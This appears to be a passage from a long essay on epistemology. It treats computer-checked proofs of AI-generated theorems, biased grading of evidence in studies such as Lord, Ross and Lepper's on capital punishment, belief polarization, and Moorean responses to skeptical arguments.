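To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. The proof is a long chain of small steps, each of which must follow one of a fixed set of rules. One rule allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Lean compares the two Ps and reports an error if they don't match. Lean doesn't estimate how likely the theorem is to be true, so it checks a proof that ETH is false in the same way as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

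The checker also requires proof of steps that everyone believes. Fortnow gives two examples in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), both from a short, well-known proof about randomized algorithms. One step requires *n*ᵏ to be smaller than 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the input and *k* is fixed. That holds for long inputs but can fail for short ones (if *k* is 2, it fails when *n* is 2, 3 or 4), so the formal proof has to treat short inputs separately. Another step relies on a computer being able to carry out a certain string of simple operations on bits in a reasonable time. Fortnow found this so obvious that he didn't mention it when he wrote out the proof in 2025, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

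A human referee would accept both steps, usually without harm. But accepting a step because its result is believable is the same habit that led most of the Plymouth students to accept invalid arguments. Mathematics also has many long, specialized proofs and few qualified people willing to check them carefully, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025).

### What is left to judge

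Lean checks that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that it matches what mathematicians mean by the informal theorem. Suppose a careless definition of running time counts a machine's steps but lets it look up the answer to any question in a single step. Lean would then accept a valid proof that 3-SAT can be solved in one step.

In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. He also mentions that Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen argue that a Lean formalization does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. That would be a problem for anyone trying to learn from the written proof. It would not threaten the theorem as long as the formal statement is right, because a theorem needs only one valid proof.

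For ETH, the formal statement differs slightly from the one in the paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Lean version has the square of log log *n* in the exponent where the paper has log log *n*. This bound is weaker, but the exponent divided by *n* still goes to zero, which is all that a refutation needs. Szeider checked the Lean statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. He explicitly declined to judge the proof, which Lean had checked without regard to what the theorem means. Neither check required an opinion on whether ETH was likely to be true.

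The axioms and the checker could also be at fault. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, which exposes an assumption that someone has slipped in, and other people can run the file through a separate checker. If the standard axioms were contradictory, they would prove every statement, so the problem would extend far beyond ETH. Gasarch expects people to find and fix some bugs in Lean, but a bug threatens a theorem only if the theorem's proof depends on it.

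### Why the low prior has to give way

A reader who finds the conclusion of a valid argument improbable can usually doubt a premise. In a computer-checked proof, the premises are axioms that the reader already relies on for the rest of mathematics, so they are hard to doubt. The proof's validity is not much easier to doubt, because the program has checked every step. Any remaining doubt must be about the translation into formal language, the axioms or the program.

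As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives "ETH is false" a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that Lean has accepted a proof of it. If ETH were false, such a file might have appeared with probability 0.1, since many true theorems go unproved for a long time. If ETH were true, the file could exist only because of an unnoticed fault, which we can give a probability of 0.001. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and the reader's probability rises to 0.84. Next, an expert reads the formal statement and finds it correct, and a second program confirms the proof. If this reduces the chance of an unnoticed fault to 0.00001, the ratio becomes 10,000 and the reader's probability rises to 0.998. A reader who had started at 0.001 would end at 0.91.

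The prior counts in this calculation exactly as it does for polar bears, but the evidence is strong enough to outweigh it. A reader who still finds the result incredible has only a few places to look for a mistake.

Fortnow had further evidence when he called the hypothesis toast. Anthropic had released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof meant to be simple. A mistranslation in OpenAI's Lean file couldn't explain those other proofs. OpenAI had also arranged for Impagliazzo, Williams and Mohan Paturi, who introduced ETH with Impagliazzo, to verify and study its proof. Fortnow's confidence was therefore reasonable even though he hadn't checked any of OpenAI's proof himself.

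### Dismissing a proof unread

Mathematicians have long dismissed proofs without reading them. In 2008 Aaronson published a list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong, to help readers decide which papers to skip. Four of the 19 comments under Fortnow's 2018 post on the blog Computational Complexity advertise the commenter's own work on P versus NP, which shows why specialists need such a list. Another commenter offers a quick test: a proof that P = NP would also have to establish certain difficult facts about circuits, and none of the proposed strategies takes this into account. That test concerns the method, so even a reader who thinks P = NP can apply it.

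Suppose that one such paper in a thousand is correct and that checking each takes two weeks. A specialist who read them all would find a correct one about every 38 years. The specialist can reasonably leave them unread and believe that any given one is probably wrong, but shouldn't claim to have found an error in it. In an unchecked manuscript, a subtle mistake may be at least as likely as a real proof, so the manuscript's existence should only slightly change the specialist's belief about its conclusion.

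Dismissing a proof because its result is hard to believe works less well when the author is a colleague. Williams found that any computation taking *t* steps needs memory of only about the square root of *t*. He spent a long time assuming that he had made a mistake, then asked two colleagues to help find it. One read no further than the abstract because the result seemed unbelievable, though it was correct. Williams's record made a real proof far more likely than in the average stranger's manuscript, and the colleague seems to have given this too little weight. Fortnow is more even-handed. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he says he assumes that any new proof is wrong until it convinces him, whatever it proves.

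Doubt about a conclusion is most useful as a reason to look for the flaw in the argument. A journal recently published an article claiming to prove P ≠ NP by showing that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires nearly exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, reply that the argument rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. Williams rejected the argument even though he thinks its conclusion is 80% likely to be true.

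Style is a poor guide to whether an AI proof is correct. The release of 6 October also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and spent weeks trying to understand the proof. On the first night she told him that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and that it cited earlier results without explaining how they could apply despite known impossibility theorems. Those flaws would be reason enough to stop reading a proof by an unknown human author. But this proof came with a Lean certificate, and Aaronson wrote the next day that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, though almost nobody had understood it. When his students told him the news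 about ETH three weeks later, he passed it on without expressing doubt.

Some results in the release had no certificate, and OpenAI retracted one result, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error. Fortnow had suggested in January 2025 that journals might eventually refuse papers until a machine had verified the proofs. A stranger's proof that P = NP would then get the same check as anyone else's, and a specialist would need to read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

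## Capital punishment studies and political arguments: grading evidence by its conclusion

Lean checks a proof regardless of what anyone thinks of the theorem, but people have to judge for themselves whether ten pairs of neighbouring American states are a fair sample for comparing murder rates. They tend to think better of a study's method when they like its result. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known demonstration of this in 1979.

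The researchers picked 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it from 151 Stanford undergraduates who had answered a survey in class. Both groups thought the existing research favoured their side. Each student read about two studies, both invented by the researchers, on whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it doesn't. Half the students read that the before-and-after comparison had found deterrence, and the other half read that the comparison of neighbours had. Each method therefore appeared equally often with each result, so a preference for one method could not explain a preference for one result.

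The students first saw only a study's result. Then they read about its method, together with criticisms and replies, and rated how well the researchers had conducted it on a scale from −8 to 8. The average ratings were:

| | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |

The opponents didn't think much of the study on their own side, but they thought even less of the other one. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, quotes two supporters on the comparison of neighbouring states. One had read that it found a deterrent effect, and praised the researchers for using "a carefully selected group of states". The other had read that it found none, and complained of "too many flaws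 in the picking of the states".

The students also reported how their views had changed. After seeing only the results, both groups said they had moved in the direction of each result. Supporters, for instance, said the study that found no deterrence had made them 0.7 points less favourable to capital punishment. After reading about the method and the criticisms, they said the same study had left them 0.7 points *more* favourable. By the end, supporters said they had shifted 1.5 points in total towards capital punishment, and opponents said they had shifted 1.7 points away from it. This is belief polarization, in which people on both sides of a disagreement become more confident after seeing the same evidence.

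It is doubtful that the students' views moved apart. Lord and his colleagues asked them how much their opinions had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after. MacCoun reviewed the later experiments and found strong support for the biased ratings but only weak support for polarization, which several experiments detected only when people rated their own change. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao distinguish between people whose moderate view becomes extreme and people who had no view and form a moderate one. They found that the first kind of change does happen after mixed evidence, but not often, and that it was just as common among people who had only written an essay or discussed the subject.

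Researchers repeated the 1979 experiment online in 2014 with 118 people, who gave the same lopsided ratings and also reported that their views had moved further apart. But the researchers had also randomly assigned other people to see different mixtures of evidence. When they compared these groups, both supporters and opponents had moved in the direction of the evidence. So a person can rate a study poorly and still learn from it.

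Lord, Ross and Lepper did not think that grading the studies unequally was a mistake in itself. They write, in a passage that the philosopher Thomas Kelly quotes in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, that people who know or strongly assume some truth may reasonably give more credence to studies that agree with it. But they objected when the students then treated the graded evidence as further support for the belief that had justified the grading, which is double counting.

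### Parapsychologists and skeptics

In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler tested both the habit of grading evidence by its conclusion and the defence of that habit. His first experiment avoided politics by giving people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues. He then showed them studies of low or high quality. According to MacCoun, people rated the studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially if the beliefs were strong. Because the issues were made up, the effect can't depend on a lifelong loyalty to one side.

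The second was a postal survey of scientists, which the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) summarizes. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics. About 74 of the parapsychologists (38%) and 39 of the skeptics (30%) replied. They read a description of a hypothetical "ganzfeld" experiment, in which a receiver in mild sensory deprivation tries to sense a picture that a sender is looking at elsewhere. Some versions of the description reported evidence of telepathy and others did not. Koehler also varied the quality of the method, including how the experimenters randomized the pictures and separated sender from receiver.

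The skeptics and the parapsychologists both rated the experiment more favourably when it supported their own view. This tendency was stronger among the skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant, and most people in both groups had not replied. The skeptics' written comments were nevertheless less critical of the good method than of the bad one, whereas the parapsychologists criticized both equally. Koehler also found that scientists endorse norms such as judging work impartially.

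### How a surprising result counts against a study

Koehler defends grading evidence by its conclusion on the grounds that good studies reach the right answer more often than bad ones. A study whose result is probably wrong is therefore more likely to be a bad one.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose a study of telepathy is reliable with probability 0.8. A reliable study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one does no better than a coin toss. A skeptic whose credence in telepathy is 0.01 reads that the study found it. If the study is reliable, the skeptic should have expected this result with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11. If it is unreliable, the probability was 0.5. By Bayes's rule, the skeptic's credence that the study is reliable falls from 0.80 to 0.46. The table gives the same calculation for three readers and both results:

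| Prior credence in telepathy | Reliability after a positive result | Reliability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

All three readers are coherent, yet they disagree about the same study. The table also matches two findings that Baccini and Hartmann list as typical of biased grading: neutral people tend not to show the bias, and firm believers show more of it than mild ones. So we cannot use those two findings to determine whether people are reasoning badly.

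This defence works only for faults that the reader can't see. The skeptic infers from the implausible result that the study probably contains an error nobody has found yet. If the report describes exactly how the experimenters randomized the pictures, the result is no reason to change one's opinion of that procedure, though it may still affect one's rating of the study as a whole. The result also matters less when the skeptic already has good grounds for trusting the study. If the skeptic had watched the experiment and put its reliability at 0.99, the positive result would lower that only to about 0.96.

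The skeptic should still learn something from the study. If the skeptic takes both possibilities about its reliability into account, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 in favour of telepathy, which raises the skeptic's credence from 1% to 4.4%. Recalculating the ratio from the lowered reliability of 0.46 would count the result twice and raise the credence to only 2.2%.

The same arithmetic confirms what Lord, Ross and Lepper said about polarization. If two such studies, one on each side, are beforehand equally likely to be reliable, their likelihood ratios are 4.6 and 1/4.6, which cancel out. Supporters and opponents may judge the two studies differently, but neither group should become more confident.

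### Knowledge, wishes and standards of proof

Bayes's rule can be applied to any prior, including one that comes from wishful thinking. The psychologist Keith Stanovich therefore argues, in *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021), that a reader's prior should affect the grading of new evidence only if the prior itself rests on evidence, as a physicist's doubts about telepathy do, and not if it expresses a general political or moral outlook. The philosopher Neil Levy replies that most people with such convictions got them from people they trust, and that the word of a trustworthy person is evidence. That seems right, but it doesn't make every inherited opinion a strong prior. If ten relatives all got their view of the death penalty from the same newspaper, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the word of one of them.

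An observer can't easily tell whether a person's doubts come from knowledge or from a wish. An experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, which MacCoun describes, gives one clue. Students took a medical test for a fictitious enzyme that could supposedly be dangerous. Those who tested positive examined the test more critically than those who tested negative, and were more than twice as likely to repeat it. This could be sensible, since healthy young people have reason to be surprised by such a result. But they also rated the disease as less serious. Doubts about the test are no reason to think the disease is milder, so a wish to be well probably influenced them too.

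Wishes and values do have a proper role when a person must either accept or reject a claim. MacCoun uses a simple formula from decision theory for how confident someone should be before accepting it:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of wrongly accepting}}{\text{cost of wrongly accepting} + \text{cost of wrongly rejecting}}$$

One person might think it four times as bad to wrongly accept that capital punishment deters murder as to wrongly reject it, because innocent people may die for nothing. That person should accept the claim only if its probability is at least 0.8. Someone who thinks the two errors equally bad needs only 0.5. If both put the probability at 0.7, the first will reject the claim and the second will accept it, although they agree about the evidence. But as MacCoun notes, a difference in values can't justify rating the strength of the evidence differently.

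### When coherent people should move apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that mixed evidence sometimes gives coherent people a reason to polarize, unlike in the cases discussed so far. This can happen when people disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

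Another of their examples involves two doctors whose patient has one of two diseases. A test finds high cholesterol, which is most likely if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. Suppose the probability of high cholesterol is 0.8 in those two cases and 0.2 in the other two. The first doctor gives disease 1 a probability of 0.6 and is 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. The second gives disease 1 a probability of 0.4 and is 90% sure that the blood sugar is high. After the test, the first doctor's probability for disease 1 rises to 0.81 and the second's falls to 0.19, even though they agree about how the test works.

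Jern and colleagues also prove when this can't happen. If two people agree on how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, the evidence must move them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if the probability of the evidence also depends on something besides the hypothesis, such as blood sugar. The same condition applies to people who start far apart and move towards each other. Any setup in which evidence can reasonably bring people together in this way can also reasonably drive them apart.

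They then apply this to the death penalty experiment. Suppose that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that each student thinks most researchers disagree with him or her. A supporter of capital punishment will then expect studies to find no deterrence whatever the truth is, so a study that finds none will be weak evidence to the supporter. A study that finds deterrence despite the researchers' bias will be much stronger evidence. For example, a supporter might think that a study would find deterrence with probability 0.4 if deterrence were real and 0.05 if it were not. A study that finds deterrence then multiplies the supporter's odds that it is real by 8, and a study that finds none multiplies them by about 0.63, so the two together multiply them by about 5. A supporter who began with a probability of 0.80 ends at 0.95, and an opponent who makes the opposite assumptions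 goes from 0.20 to 0.05.

This is a rather strained explanation of the 1979 experiment. Lord, Ross and Lepper had chosen students who thought that the existing research supported their views, so those students would have had to think that most researchers rejected the conclusion of their own research. Someone who considers a field biased could think this, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the students did. At least one group would also have been wrong about what most researchers believed, since the majority can't be on both sides. People can polarize coherently because they share no accurate picture of what the experts believe, so finding out should bring them closer together.

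### The order in which evidence arrives

Kelly does not accept Lord, Ross and Lepper's view that people may discount studies that conflict with a well-founded belief. He first considers a more extreme policy, taken from a paradox due to Saul Kripke. If capital punishment deters murder, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading. Someone who believes in deterrence might therefore decide to ignore all such evidence. Gilbert Harman found the mistake in this reasoning. The belief may justify expecting any future counterevidence to be misleading, but once some arrives, the belief may no longer be justified.

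Kelly's own objection is that the order in which people happen to acquire evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. Suppose that two equally reliable authorities disagree, and someone with no opinion consults both. Under the policy of ignoring counterevidence, this person will believe whichever authority has the nearer office, because they will visit that one first. Kelly points out that discounting counterevidence instead of ignoring it has the same fault in a milder form, even if the original belief was well founded, because whichever side presents its evidence first still has an advantage.

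Koehler's defence survives this apparent threat if the reader is willing to revise earlier grades. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.5 in deterrence and uses the reliability figures from the telepathy example. A first study finds deterrence. Its reliability stays at 0.80, since neither result would have been surprising, and the reader's credence in deterrence rises to 0.82. Then a second study finds no deterrence, and its reliability falls to 0.66. Stopping there would give the first study an unfair advantage, because the second study also casts doubt on it. The first study's reliability should therefore fall to 0.66 too, and the credence in deterrence should return to 0.5. The result is the same whichever study comes first. Kelly's argument therefore counts against people who discount new evidence without revising their grades for the old evidence, which is probably what most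 people do.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Kelly observes that people usually pay more attention to evidence against their beliefs than to evidence for them. Kari Edwards and Edward Smith found this in 1996, and MacCoun reports that the extra scrutiny was greatest among people with the strongest emotional convictions. Michael Mahoney had found the same thing by accident in an earlier experiment. He sent experts in behaviour modification different versions of a manuscript that all described the same method. Those whose version had unwelcome results were more likely to notice a mistake that Mahoney had not meant to include.

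Kelly defends this extra attention. A real flaw is just as good a reason to reject a study when the person who found it was hoping to find one, and the same is true of a plausible alternative explanation. Suppose a state with capital punishment has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. A believer in deterrence will probably credit the death penalty, whereas a skeptic will look for another cause and may find a plausible one. The skeptic should then be less impressed by the figures than the believer, because how strongly evidence supports an explanation depends partly on which rival explanations one knows about. Scientists also put more effort into results that their theories can't explain, and few people think this unreasonable.

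Kelly holds that how long to spend on a study is a practical question, which may depend on whether one has a plane to catch, but that how confident to be afterwards depends only on the evidence. The evidence includes the data and everything else one knows that bears on the question, such as flaws and rival explanations. Two people who saw the same studies in a different order may have found different flaws, in which case they no longer have the same evidence and may reasonably disagree. Kelly thus reconciles extra scrutiny with his principle that order shouldn't matter.

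But someone who looks for flaws only in unwelcome studies can end up far too confident, even if every study they reject is bad. Suppose there are ten studies for deterrence and ten against, and four in each group have a serious flaw that only a careful reader would notice. A believer in deterrence examines the ten studies against it, rightly rejects four, and is left with ten studies for and six against. If each study has a likelihood ratio of 2, the surplus of four multiplies the odds of deterrence by 16 and raises the believer's probability from 0.60 to 0.96. Examining all twenty studies with equal care would have left six on each side and the probability at 0.60.

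Kelly advises people who know about this tendency to be less confident of beliefs it has probably strengthened, particularly old ones that they first held for poor reasons. He compares them to someone who has heard about a man named Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on the bad news and withholds the good. That person's low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until they learn what the acquaintance has been doing, at which point they should revise it. Kelly excuses people who have never heard of belief polarization for the same reason.

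The philosopher Alireza Fatollahi is more permissive. Like Evans and Over, he accepts selective scrutiny as a way to save effort. He also thinks that people may sometimes discount evidence on a question they have settled, unless the evidence is especially strong, because without some such policy nobody could close a question. This is persuasive for a chemist who gets another letter about a perpetual motion machine. It is less persuasive for deterrence, where the question isn't settled and the contrary evidence comes from the same kind of research as the supporting evidence. Saving effort is also no reason to skip Kelly's correction, which takes no time.

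In a later experiment, Lord and his colleagues asked people to consider how they would have rated a study if it had found the opposite. MacCoun reports that this eliminated the bias, while telling people to be unbiased did not. Considering the opposite result makes readers apply the same standard to both. They can also see which of their objections are about the method, since those would still apply if the result were reversed.

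### The same sentences with different conclusions

Political arguments allow a stricter test, because researchers can keep the evidence the same and change only the claim it is meant to support. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann did this in the last of three experiments published in the journal *Cognition* in 2025. Hedrih (2025) describes the experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

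Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote good and bad arguments about ten disputed claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. Each participant saw arguments about eight of these claims. The good arguments gave statistics or causes, for instance that the rate of gun homicides in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 comparable countries. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. In a preliminary test, the researchers had 49 people compare the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

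In the first experiment, participants said how strongly they believed each claim and then rated arguments about it. They rated the good arguments higher than the bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument's conclusion had roughly three times as large an effect. Stating their beliefs first might have made them think they were supposed to use them, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first. This made no apparent difference. The ratio depends on the materials, and would probably have been lower if the bad arguments had been worse. Still, the results show that people's opinions can outweigh a difference in quality that is plain when the arguments are side by side.

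The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some of its bad arguments used inconsistent evidence, part of it for the claim and part against. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions had essentially the same sentences in a different order, but ended with opposite conclusions. Participants on both sides gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

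Koehler's defence doesn't cover this. In a study of telepathy, a procedure produces the result, so an unlikely result may point to a fault in the procedure. In this study, Deans-Browne and Singmann simply placed the conclusion after the evidence. A reader might distrust any author who draws such a conclusion and therefore doubt the facts in the text, but that doubt would also apply to the facts that support the reader's own side. Baccini and Hartmann's defence, that an argument can reveal how well a claim fits with a person's other beliefs, doesn't help much either. Both versions contain the same information, so any difference in how well the two conclusions fit mostly existed beforehand and belongs in the prior.

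Jern and colleagues' approach is more promising. Evidence for a claim is evidence against its denial, so the same sentences can't be a good argument for both. A left-leaning reader might give the sentences supporting the left-leaning claim a likelihood ratio of 3, and those supporting the right-leaning claim a ratio of 2 in the other direction. Together they favour the left-leaning claim by a ratio of 1.5, so this reader should rate the left-leaning version higher. A right-leaning reader with different background beliefs might reverse the numbers. Hedrih concludes that the ratings came from people's prior beliefs and not from the argument itself. This is a little too quick, because an argument includes its conclusion, and the evidence may support one conclusion better than the other.

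This excuse works only if people weighed the two halves of the evidence against each other, and they probably didn't. A ratio of 1.5 is weak, so anyone who had weighed them would call even the preferred version a weak argument. But participants rated the inconsistent arguments above the appeals to authority. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that this surprised the researchers, since the inconsistent arguments "did not make much sense if you read them carefully". Asking people to rate each sentence without the conclusion would show whether they thought one half was stronger.

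They may instead have rated how likely each conclusion was. If the two halves balance exactly, the evidence should not change anyone's beliefs. A person with a credence of 0.9 in the left-leaning claim would still have 0.9 in it and 0.1 in its denial. Those numbers are coherent as final beliefs, but they don't measure how good the arguments are, because the evidence has added no support to either claim. Showing people both versions together would make this obvious, since anyone who still called one argument good and the other bad would have to identify the sentences that made the difference.

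## Moore's hand and Zeno's arrow: rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

Philosophers sometimes reject an argument without saying which step in it is wrong. The usual example is G. E. Moore's answer to skepticism about the external world. Perhaps someone who seems to be looking at a hand is really a brain in a vat, and scientists are feeding it false experiences. Williamson gives the skeptic's argument in this form:

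- If I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, then I don't know that this is a human hand.
- I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat.
- Therefore, I don't know that this is a human hand.

Moore's reply shares the opening premise:

- If I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat, then I don't know that this is a human hand.
- I know that this is a human hand.
- Therefore, I know that I am not a brain in a vat.

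Philosophers usually credit Moore with this way of arguing, and the Moorean shift is named after him, though at least one scholar, Thomas Baldwin, doubts that he meant to argue this way. The skeptic uses the rule modus ponens to infer "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". Moore uses modus tollens to infer "not A" from "if A, then B" and "not B".

Both arguments are valid, so we can't use logic to choose between them. The choice of rule doesn't matter either, because "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", so we can rewrite Moore's reply as modus ponens and the skeptic's argument as modus tollens. At most one of them is sound, but to find out which, we would have to settle the question in dispute.

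### What Moore's comparison adds

Moore chose between the two sides by comparing how certain he was of their claims. According to a summary in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an online essay about such reversals, he found the skeptics' reasons for their premises no more plausible than his own reasons for believing ordinary things about the world.

Suppose a reader gives a credence of 0.95 to the shared "if … then" premise, 0.7 to "I don't know that I am not a brain in a vat" and 0.99 to "I know that this is a hand". These three claims can't all be true, so the reader's uncertainties about them (1 minus each credence) must add up to at least 1, but here they total only 0.36. Moore's comparison suggests making up the missing 0.64 by lowering the reader's credence in the least certain claim from 0.7 to 0.06. Coherence doesn't require this choice, but the comparison gives a reason for it.

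The Moorean shift is the opposite of conclusion-blind assessment, because it uses an opinion of the conclusion to judge a premise. But it still requires some examination of the premises, since someone who has looked only at the conclusion can't tell whether it is less believable than the denial of a premise.

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that Moore did not know the things he claimed to know. In a remark Lemos quotes in *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*, Wittgenstein wrote that these things "stand fast" for both Moore and himself because treating them as solid is part of our method of doubting and inquiring. On this view, Moore's claim that he has a hand isn't simply better supported by evidence than its rivals. On Vanrie's partly similar reading, in *What we all know*, Moore was reminding skeptics that they share a settled understanding of ordinary statements with everyone else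 and can't leave it behind when they do philosophy. If so, he was appealing to something the skeptic already accepted, and not just reporting how sure he felt.

### The undecided reader

Williamson calls an argument a "pantomeme" if it is reasonable to resist it just by denying its conclusion, and he fears that very many philosophical arguments are like this. For example, W. V. Quine argued for ontological relativity, the view that there may be no fact about whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to something much stranger. Hilary Putnam agreed that metaphysical realism leads to ontological relativity but found that view unacceptable, so he concluded that metaphysical realism was wrong. Someone with no opinion yet who reads both has a reasonable argument on each side and, Williamson thinks, no way to reach a reasoned opinion.

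Intuition won't help the newcomer much. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that people can perceive relations of probability between propositions, but Frank Ramsey replied that he didn't perceive any. Williamson argues that appealing to evidence fails for a similar reason, since each side denies that the other's premise is evidence.

Making the arguments less ambitious doesn't solve the problem either, because the reversal also works with probabilities. When "if A, then B" is certain, a 0.9 probability that A is true makes B at least 0.9 likely to be true, and a 0.9 probability that B is false makes A at least 0.9 likely to be false.

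In one of Williamson's versions, the reversal is stronger than the original. Suppose B has a probability of 0.9 given A. Someone certain of A should give B a probability of at least 0.9. Someone certain that B is false must give A a probability of zero, because if A had any probability, B would have at least nine tenths as much. This holds only if the 0.9 stays fixed, which it often shouldn't. A doctor who thinks that 90% of measles patients get a rash, and then sees a patient without one, shouldn't rule out measles. For this patient, the probability of a rash given measles is no longer 0.9. If measles and some disease that never causes a rash were equally likely beforehand, the probability of measles falls to about 0.09.

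Williamson may also be too pessimistic about the undecided reader. Suppose the reader starts with a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in B and sees no connection between them. Learning that A implies B rules out one of four equally likely possibilities, "A without B". The reader's credence in B should rise to two thirds, and their credence in A should fall to one third. The reader is still unsure, but has learned something from the premise that both sides accept.

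### Two ways to break the tie

One of Williamson's two remedies is to appeal to normal informal standards of what is reasonable, meaning those that people widely follow. By those standards, someone holding up a hand in front of their face would be unreasonable to deny knowing that it is a hand. The same standards don't seem to support the skeptic's claim that nobody knows they aren't a brain in a vat. Researchers could check both points with questionnaires, which would give the undecided reader public evidence and shift the burden of proof to the skeptic.

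Williamson, Jürgen Landes and Christian Wallmann wrote such a questionnaire for another dispute. A goat farmer knows that the next goat to be born, Ashley, has a 0.7 chance of being brown. The questionnaire asks how confident the farmer should be that Ashley will be brown. They expect the answer 0.7. The answer is still 0.7 if the farmer also learns something unrelated, such as that a goat named Finley has escaped. In the last case, the farmer learns instead that Ashley and another goat, Francis, are identical twins, so either both are brown or neither is. They say the answer is again 0.7 if the farmer has no other evidence about Francis.

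These answers look harmless, but together they imply that the farmer's initial credence that Francis is brown was exactly 0.5. Call that credence *f*. If the farmer saw no connection between the two colours before hearing about the twins, the probability that both goats are brown was 0.7*f*, and the probability that neither is brown was 0.3(1 − *f*). Learning that the colours match therefore leaves Ashley at 0.7 only if

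$$\frac{0.7f}{0.7f + 0.3(1-f)} = 0.7$$

and the only solution is *f* = 0.5. This is an instance of the Principle of Indifference, which tells people to give even odds to a simple claim when they have no evidence about it. Many philosophers reject that principle, and they can reverse the argument by rejecting the answer about the twins. A farmer who had started at 0.9 for Francis, for instance, should raise Ashley to about 0.95. Williamson replies that ordinary standards support the answers but don't support denying the principle. A critic could say that the answer about the twins looked ordinary only until someone worked out what it implied.

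The other remedy is to give a vague word in a premise an exact interpretation that is clearly better than its rivals. Williamson's example is the Dutch book argument for coherence, which interprets a credence as a betting rate. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If they also have a credence of 0.6 that it won't rain, they will pay $1.20 for two tickets that together pay exactly a dollar. An opponent must now find fault with the mathematics, the interpretation or the assumption that it is irrational to accept a sure loss. Some opponents reject the interpretation, since people often have different prices for buying and selling a bet.

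Williamson admits that these remedies only shift the burden of proof. They also depend on which standards people follow and whether those standards tend to lead to true beliefs. Someone convinced that the problem has no solution could reverse his argument for appealing to ordinary standards and conclude that those standards have no authority.

### Can an argument overturn common sense?

*Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* (Rinard 2013) starts from a case in which most philosophers agree that common sense was wrong. People naturally think there is a single answer to whether Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time. According to special relativity, the answer depends on the reference frame, and no frame is more correct than any other. The rival neo-Lorentzian theory makes all the same predictions but keeps the common-sense view by adding that one frame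 is the right one. Scientists prefer special relativity because it is simpler.

But "prefer simpler theories" is a philosophical assumption. Rinard argues that if special relativity can overturn common sense, this assumption must deserve more confidence than the common-sense belief it helps defeat. An argument whose assumptions all deserve that much confidence could therefore overturn common sense too.

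One objection is that the success of science supports the scientists' assumption. Rinard replies that an imagined first scientist, with all the evidence for special relativity but no history of successful science to point to, could still reasonably prefer the simpler theory. Another objection is that beliefs about simultaneity are less basic than the belief that one has hands. Rinard replies that evidence could count even against having hands. Suppose doctors need tissue from human hands to cure cancer, and a volunteer agrees to surgery that will replace both hands with perfect imitations. On waking, the volunteer sees what look like ordinary hands but should conclude that they are fake.

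Rinard also questions Moore's comparison. If "plausible" means how a claim seems before anyone has thought about it, the more plausible claim can be the wrong one to keep. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones. The principle that two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off exactly seems less obvious. But 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, and most people who think this through keep the principle and give up their first impression.

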